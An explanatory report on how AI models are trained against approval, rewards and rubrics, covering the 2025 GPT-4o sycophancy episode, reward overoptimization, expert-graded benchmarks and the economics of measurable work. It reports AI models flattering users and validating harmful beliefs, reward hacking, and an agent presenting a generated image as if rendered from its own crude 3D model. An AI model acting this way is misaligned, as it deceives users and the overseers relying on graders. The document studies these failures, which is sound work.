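Only 60% of people preferred the agreeable reply, but with enough training the assistant gives it nearly every time. The result also depends on how often the assistant gave that reply before training. If it had gone along with the mistake in only one reply in 1,000, a β of 5 would raise that to about seven in 1,000.

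Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts justify. To see how often reward models encourage it, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The sycophantic replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. When the researchers picked a model's highest-scoring reply from more and more attempts, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

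### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and being liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that April added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data.

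Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company still considers the buttons informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. This may be because the person rating the reply also wrote the message it answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such people reward agreement more than independent raters do because they are more likely to share any mistake in the message. OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

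The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

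The company therefore had to choose between good metrics and a vague unease, and it released the update because of the user trial. But such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users liked being flattered, flattery would have improved the trial results, just as it had increased the new reward.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to expert testers and planned to let volunteers try some models early. Its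 first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Flattery and its effects on users

GPT-4o's sycophancy was not unusual. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every one of the selected posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

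They also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. For half of them, the model endorsed what they had done about as readily as leading commercial systems do, and for the rest it disapproved. Compared with the second group, the first felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and was about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The study had no neutral version, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproving model changing people's minds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises other research in which people who had talked with agreeable models rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

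*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was still right on 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the version told to flatter. In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for those who used the version with no special instructions.

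The flattering version earned no higher ratings than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users often. On three sets of two-choice questions, the ordinary model matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would match it about 50% of the time. It is unclear whether people disliked the accuracy-first version's disagreement or its tone, because the instructions affected both. Another 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails they were writing, and an AI model graded the final emails as about equally good across versions.

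In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages they had written to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. The models did so at rates from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had suspected that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, and this result makes that more plausible.

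Rates in ordinary use may be lower, since most users aren't trying to trap the model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Another Claude model graded the conversations, so it may have missed flattery that Claude models tend to rate as reasonable. None of these studies covers the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026.

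### Training too hard on a learned reward

A reward model learns from a limited number of choices, so some of its scores are wrong. The harder a developer trains an assistant for high scores, the more the assistant produces replies that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained assistants on the smaller models' scores, and then scored the assistants' replies with the large model.

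The large model's score, which stood for true quality, first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. One way to push towards a high score is to generate n replies and keep the one that scores highest. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that

true quality = d · (α − β · d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the assistant's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the earlier one). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, true quality rises from 0 to 0.83 with the best of 10 replies, peaks at 1.00 with the best of about 150, and falls to 0.66 with the best of 60,000. The researchers proposed the formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the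 second d.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. Some newer methods train the assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that nearly the same formula fits. How the curve depends on the amount of data is less settled, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this relationship.

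These experiments cover errors in predicting what raters would choose. They can't detect when the raters themselves choose badly, because they treat the large model's judgement as the truth. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have come partly from bad choices by raters, since real users liked the model in the trial. A more accurate reward model would not have fixed that, and might have learned users' preference for agreement more exactly.

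### Valued features outside the measure

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a measure omits something people value. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100 because users' attention is limited. The system maximises only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The starting values in the table are invented.

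| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Measured value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does good, because revenue and engagement rise a lot while variety and well-being fall a little. Past the midpoint, the losses are larger than the gains.

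The general theorem assumes that people want more of every feature, that more of any feature uses up some of a limited resource, and that the system goes on raising its measure as far as it can. Total value then eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever features the measure includes, under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each feature adds less and less value relative to its cost as it grows.
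- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough. In the table, the loss is limited because variety and well-being stop at zero.

The theorem resembles the multitask model, except that this system never stops, while the worker in that model stops when the bonus no longer justifies more effort.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to forbid the system from changing the omitted features, which is hard if nobody can list them. The other is to keep revising the measure. If the system wastes no resources, it is safe for a while to reward the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the table, that means rewarding revenue and engagement until the midpoint, then stopping or changing the measure. The system must change things slowly enough for the designers to notice and react in time.

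Training on approval only partly meets the theorem's assumptions. Developers do stop training, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Approval also partly reflects accuracy, because users give lower ratings when they notice errors. Training meets the assumptions most closely when users can't tell that they are wrong, because correcting them then lowers approval and does nothing to raise it.

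### Correcting for what approval misses

People's choices contain a good deal of information about quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people compared replies, and calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among paid raters recruited by Anthropic, 8.6 among visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws raters from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because it often appeared where the user was right.

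But when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. Developers can therefore reduce the problem through their choice of raters and what they ask them to judge. The researchers did not train any models on these data, but training can magnify a small bias, as the earlier example of the 60% preference shows.

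A more direct correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example it is 0.4, the difference between the two scores. However, the developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement. An assistant trained against a faulty detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which would be a form of reward hacking.

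Developers can also grade replies against written principles. Anthropic invented conversations about relationships in which users pushed back or gave a one-sided account, and had one copy of Claude grade another's replies against the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier ones had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic can't say how much the new training contributed, because much else had changed between the two models.

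The wording of the principles can affect how often a model agrees inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on the 20 sets of criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, the rate rose for some and fell for others.

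There is less evidence about expert raters. At OpenAI, some experts sensed a problem that the user trial had not revealed, but they did not identify what it was. This single episode doesn't show how often experts would do better than users.

Longer-term outcomes are closer to what advice is for, but some of them would reward flattery too. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a sycophantic model, so a developer who counted returning users would encourage sycophancy. Asking people later whether they are satisfied can catch regret that an earlier rating would miss, but it can also fail. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, describes about 50 cases in which users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached and often regretted it at once. A rating made before they sent the message would have missed the regret.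 In about 50 other cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had validated, and most kept those beliefs even after losses such as broken relationships, so their satisfaction would not have shown that the advice was good. Both kinds of case were very rare. Anthropic can't tell from its transcripts what people did after a conversation, and suggests interviewing them later.

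## Professional work graded by experts and rubrics

Someone with no legal training can tell whether a contract summary is easy to read, but probably not whether it leaves out an important clause. AI developers who want to measure professional work therefore pay members of the profession to judge it. Two good analysts may write quite different reports from the same accounts, so experts can't mark most of this work against an answer key. Developers instead ask an expert which of two pieces of work is better, or have experts list in advance what good work should contain.

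### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark based on expert comparisons. It covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total pay, provided at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital.

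Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work from their jobs into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that a professional made in response. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI gave the same request to several AI models. Other professionals in the occupation then ranked the models' work against a human professional's without knowing which was which, although Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Work from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

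The graders often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score v of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For any two graders,

agreement = 1 − |v₁ − v₂|

Two professionals agreed 71% of the time on this measure, compared with 50% if each had picked a winner at random. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, they preferred it in about 23% of their ratings. They most often rated it usable but weaker, and in about 29% of ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic.

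Presentation also affected the results. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when a prompt told it to check its work, and most of the prompt's instructions were about layout and formatting.

A high win rate doesn't translate directly into time saved, because someone still has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

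expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's output took 109. GPT-5 took less than five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so a professional who reviewed its output and redid the task whenever it lost would need about 360 minutes on average. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but a professional using it was only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it. Even if GPT-5 won every time, reviewing all its work would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

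The tasks also leave out much of what professionals do before they start writing. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted that models seemed weaker in occupations that involve building relationships over time or working out what a client really wants.

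### Whole projects and the reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 complete freelance projects, most from people who worked through the hiring site Upwork. The projects include product designs, animated videos, floor plans and computer games. Each has the client's brief, any files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered.

Three trained evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

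The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was likely because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI produces more complex work.

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025, with very different results.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
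|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Grader's question | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept this in place of the freelancer's? |
| Average time to grade | More than an hour | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5's result | Preferred in 39% of comparisons | Accepted in 1.7% of projects |

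The kind of work explains the gap between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results better than the client standard does, because work slightly worse than the freelancer's can still pass. Agents in the Remote Labor Index delivered corrupted files, drawings made of basic shapes and, in one case, an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. They did well on some projects closer to those in GDPval, such as writing reports and coding interactive charts. Project length seems to matter less, at least within the Remote Labor Index, where later models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

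The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 15.8% rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. All three models predate the leading companies' autumn releases.

Some of this progress came from better conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists a limit of $30 per project for the original agents. Fable 5 could spend $150, had more professional software, and revised its work after criticism from a second agent.

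The newest GDPval results come from a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo score of 1866. Elo scores are calculated from wins and losses between competitors, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In an earlier edition, an AI model picked the winners, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains. The score measures how Opus 5.5 performs against other models, not how often a professional would prefer its work to a colleague's, so it can't be compared with the 47.6% from 2025 or the 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index.

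Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve working with a client or a team, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. This removed some of the work that is hardest to measure before grading began.

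### From a rubric to a reward

Expert comparisons take too much expert time to be used for training. To test one model on the 220 tasks, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work for one person, and reinforcement learning can involve far more than 1,980 attempts.

A rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading work, lets experts do most of their part in advance. Training with one works as follows:

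1. An expert writes a request and a rubric that gives each criterion a number of points.
2. The model in training writes several responses.
3. A second AI model, the grader, checks each response against the criteria and awards points.
4. The score becomes the reward, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, use this formula to grade how agents carry out tasks on websites:

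score = points earned / maximum points, counting only the criteria that apply

If a user asks for organic blueberries, with ordinary ones as a fallback, the criterion about ordinary blueberries applies only when the organic ones are out of stock.

Suppose a company wants a memo on whether to renew its warehouse lease for five years, and an expert writes a rubric worth ten points.

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
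|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct cost of renewing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compares it with the cost of at least one other site | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| States the deadline for giving notice | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Memo A compares the warehouse with a site that is too small for the company's lorries. Memo B's site is one the company could use, and the memo warns that the contract with the company's biggest customer ends in two years, which makes a five-year lease risky. An expert would prefer B, but both memos earn a reward of 0.8. If the average reward in the group is 0.6, both get an advantage of +0.2, and training reinforces them equally. If the model writes nine memos like A for every one like B, these rewards do not favour a shift towards B.

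The expert could add a criterion about the size of the other site, but the next memo might have a different fault. Some professional requirements are also so familiar that nobody thinks to state them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent asked to make a refund, who should also get confirmation first and report back afterwards. Their system for writing verifiers looks up the rules that apply to a task in a library of 19,603 such rules, nearly all for finance and law.

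AI-written rubrics can also be too demanding. Rosset and colleagues found that AI models often invented requirements the user had never mentioned. Some criteria also overlapped, so the agent lost points several times for one early mistake. When a model wrote the rubric and graded the work in one step, it tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done.

How a developer combines the points also matters. If a document has a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, it will score 90% on average but has only a 12% chance of meeting them all. On a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, the models ranked 5th to 15th met every criterion on only about 6 to 13% of tasks. This all-or-nothing score may be closer to what a client needs, since one missed deadline can spoil an otherwise good memo. But a model trained with it as the reward would learn little while most attempts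 still failed.

### How reliable the automatic graders are

OpenAI trained an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. It did less well on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and other research has found that AI models tend to favour their own writing.

The Remote Labor Index is a stronger reason for caution about AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched that of human graders. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

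Even if the judge had passed every project that people passed, people would still have rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved. A developer who used its verdicts as rewards would mostly reward unacceptable work. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help compare them.

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the 3D model. A judge can miss this because noticing it requires opening the 3D file and comparing it with the picture, and AI agents are still poor at operating that kind of software.

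Automatic grading works better when the evidence is easier to see. Rosset and colleagues' verifier for web tasks checks each criterion against the most relevant screenshots, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It wrongly approved 1 to 8% of failed attempts, while two older verifiers approved at least 22% and 45%. An expert took three weeks and 32 experiments to reach this accuracy, and better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement. In earlier research they cite, at least 30% of the attempts approved by each AI judge of web agents had failed.

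### Quality that the rubric does not name

In the multitask model, rewarding one part of a job can help or harm the rest. Practice at calculating lease costs might improve an AI model's memos in general, much as bonuses for reading and mathematics in India were accompanied by better results in science. It might also teach the AI model to mention everything a grader could be looking for, which would make the recommendation hard to find.

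There is little direct evidence on which of these happens in professional work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they replaced the rubrics with a single overall judgement. This shows that the rubrics missed something important, but it doesn't show what training would have done to it.

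The Center for AI Safety reports that a critic improved Fable 5's results by checking each project against the brief and sending it back until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This is somewhat encouraging, but Fable 5's parameters didn't change during the process. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained repeatedly against the same grader and can learn what the grader overlooks.

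Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with small models is a more direct test. Criteria that never mentioned sycophancy slightly increased it. But those criteria were for values such as social harmony, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of a typical rubric for a legal or financial task.

Some evaluators now combine rubrics with comparisons. AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark whose results Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, uses a rubric for requirements that a grader can verify and comparisons for the quality of analysis and presentation. The same combination could serve as a reward. In the lease example, a comparison would let a grader prefer memo B if the grader understood warehouses well enough to see why B was better.

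### A score for choosing experiments

Research judgement seems hard to measure because a sensible experiment can still fail. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores part of it by holding the problem constant and measuring how quickly a researcher makes progress.

The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The system under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments on a single graphics processor, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. This setup tests how well the system chooses experiments separately from how well it programs. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and could not use AI to design experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard for comparison.

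The main metric is

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model used all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had passed after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is good evidence that it was more efficient than the best human attempts, though the size of its lead is uncertain. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

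How fast models appear to be improving depends on the metric. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how quickly they reached those scores, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

The experts and models also had a clear target, because each task came with a scoring program. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this program and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts had been given the scoring program. Still, researchers often have to work out what to measure, and this seems to be harder for the models than improving a score they can see.

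Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that were easy to check, and the metric doesn't cover whether a problem is worth solving. They looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found that every main component already existed in published research. The same was true of the human experts' submissions. The strongest human experts did show better judgement in one respect, because they measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

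Other benchmarks cover more of the choice of experiment. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent starts from a published paper and decides what to test. TASTE, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and scores a model by whether it prefers the same proposal in each pair as experienced researchers. Researchers agree with those preferences only about 77% of the time. A model that correctly backed an unpopular proposal would lose points in TASTE, whereas in TasteVal it would gain them if the experiment worked.

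### Paying to make work trainable

Turning a job into something AI can practise takes a lot of paid work. A training environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and a verifier. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe start-ups that build these environments as virtual offices, with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser. They also cite a report that OpenAI expects the whole economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI learning from records of how professionals do their jobs.

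Experts supply the tasks and the standards. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour and spent about 30 hours designing and building each task. Buying existing work can be much cheaper. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples from freelancers for an average of $41 each, while the projects in the final benchmark had originally cost $633 on average. A freelancer who sells a finished project loses nothing at the time, though the project may help to test or train a competitor.

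Employers can also collect training data from their own staff. Meta has begun to record employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents that can do office tasks on their own. In Wilson's terms, the recordings make the activity observable but not the outcome. A recording of a manager writing a reorganisation plan shows every edit, but someone still has to decide whether the plan was good before a developer can reward a model for producing a similar one.

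An environment is worth building if the wages it could save exceed its cost. Suppose one costs $10 million and would save 1% of an occupation's pay. For 500,000 clerks earning $40,000 each, it would save $200 million a year. For 2,000 specialists on the same pay, it would save $800,000 a year and take more than 12 years to recover its cost. OpenAI used similar logic to choose occupations for GDPval, favouring the mostly digital ones with the largest total pay.

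Finance, law, software and AI research feature heavily in the benchmarks and rule libraries described here. These fields pay well and produce documents or programs that someone can inspect. Clerical work such as payroll pays less per person, but it ranks near the top of the feasibility index because its results are easy to check. These sources are only a rough guide to where companies spend money, since they may pay for environments that they never make public.

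Construction, farming and repair work offer little to this market because most of the tasks are physical. Some work done entirely on a computer is also hard to sell as a training environment. For online tutoring, a developer would have to simulate a pupil who gets confused, bored and encouraged as real children do, and then find out months later whether a real child had learned more.

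## How measurability shifts pay, hiring and investment

If AI makes measurable work cheap, people whose work is hard to measure, such as tutors, might hope to earn more. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict such a shift in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In their model, each task has a cost for getting AI to do it and a cost for having a person verify the result.

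### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The model defines the costs as

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience

A task is complex if AI would have to measure many things to do it well. Available knowledge includes published research and firms' private records. Computing power and knowledge both grow, so the cost to automate keeps falling, but the cost to verify doesn't tend to fall. Experience reduces it, because a seasoned expert can often tell how work will turn out before the result is known, but experienced people also charge more. If doubling an expert's experience triples the wage, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

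AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. A firm pays to verify a task when verification costs less than the firm's budget for checking. These two cut-offs divide work into four zones, which the table shows for a firm with ten equally important tasks. AI can do six of the tasks for less than the human wage, the firm can afford to verify five, and three meet both conditions.

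| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (3 tasks) | Runaway risk zone (3 tasks) |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone (2 tasks) | Pure tacit zone (2 tasks) |

Payroll would fall in the safe industrial zone. A ten-year corporate strategy would fall in the runaway risk zone, because AI can write one in minutes but nobody will know for years whether it was any good.

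Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger with the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify. Here it is 0.6 − 0.5, or only 0.1. Yet three tasks in ten are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the two tasks in the artisan zone, and being able to check those does nothing to catch mistakes in the others. In general,

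measurability gap = share of tasks in the risk zone − share of tasks in the artisan zone

The gap therefore measures the unverified work correctly if AI can cheaply do everything that people can afford to verify, since the artisan zone is then empty. If people can afford to verify everything that AI does cheaply, the gap is zero or negative, and Catalini and colleagues correctly count a negative gap as zero. In all other cases the gap understates the unverified work. For example, if the firm found a cheap way to verify one of the two tasks in the pure tacit zone, the gap would fall to zero even though the same three tasks remained in the risk zone.

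Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from the risk zone itself. They use the gap as an approximation because the two measures converge as AI becomes able to do everything cheaply. Before then, the difference can matter a good deal. In their model, AI's work drifts away from what people want unless people spend time correcting it, and it settles at

alignment = oversight / (oversight + sensitivity × gap)

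Alignment is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the work matches people's intentions. With oversight at 0.1 and sensitivity at 1, a gap of 0.1 gives an alignment of 0.5. Alignment is 0.25 if the formula uses the firm's three unverified tasks instead.

### Pay for judgement and for taking the blame

Firms may use AI for tasks they can't afford to verify, especially if someone else pays for the damage. Suppose a firm uses AI to draft 1,000 contracts, and 2% contain a mistake that costs $100,000, for a total of $2 million. A lawyer could find all the mistakes for $500,000. A firm that must pay for all the damage will hire the lawyer, but a firm that pays for less than a quarter of it saves money by skipping the review. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect experts to find work mainly where the law or insurers make firms pay for failures, as in health care and finance.

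They predict that competition will push the price of measurable work down towards the cost of computing, however much training the work once required. Pay would move to people who decide what AI should do, verify its output or accept liability for it. A structural engineer, for example, would earn money for signing off a design that AI had produced. Some performers and craftsmen would also earn more because customers value having a human do the work. *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's summary for managers, quotes Catalini's name for the business of guaranteeing AI's work, "liability as a service". In the model, the best experts would gather in a few firms rich enough to cover large losses.

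These higher earnings could be temporary, because work loses its protection once someone finds a way to measure it, and developers who pay for training environments are trying to find such ways. In *What Gets Measured, AI Will Automate*, Catalini, Wu and Zhang (2025) advised business leaders to build skills that are hard to quantify, but the better those skills pay, the more a developer gains by quantifying them.

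Pay for unmeasured work might not rise in the first place. Childcare, for example, is hard to measure and pays badly in many countries. If AI pushed people out of measurable jobs, more of them would compete for jobs that are hard to measure, which would hold wages down. Catalini and colleagues take the wage as given in their core model, so it can't show whether this competition would outweigh any upward pressure on pay.

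Their advice to investors follows the same logic as their prediction about pay. They expect AI to make ordinary execution too cheap to be profitable, so they recommend investing in long-term research, new physical technology and verification tools. But the long wait that protects long-term research from automation also deters investors, as it does in drug development. AI would have to make the alternatives much less profitable before private investors moved their money into slow projects.

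### How an economy could run short of experts

Catalini and colleagues describe two ways in which automation could reduce the supply of people able to verify it. They call one the "missing junior loop". Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a firm that gives this work to AI also stops training its future experts. In the simpler version of the model,

yearly change in experience = routine work + practice − rate of loss × experience

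Experience therefore settles at (routine work + practice) / rate of loss. Suppose people spend 60% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice exercises, and lose 5% of their experience each year. Experience settles at 0.7 / 0.05, or 14. If AI does half of the routine work, experience eventually falls to 8, and verification costs 75% more. The decline is slow, and after five years experience is still 12.7. To prevent the decline, people would have to increase practice from 10% to 40% of their time.

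AI could make practice more effective by simulating difficult cases, but Catalini and colleagues point out that if someone can simulate a task perfectly, AI can learn it too. Their equation, however, leaves out what people learn by verifying. A junior lawyer who spends the day looking for mistakes in AI-written contracts presumably learns something about contracts, though perhaps less than by writing them.

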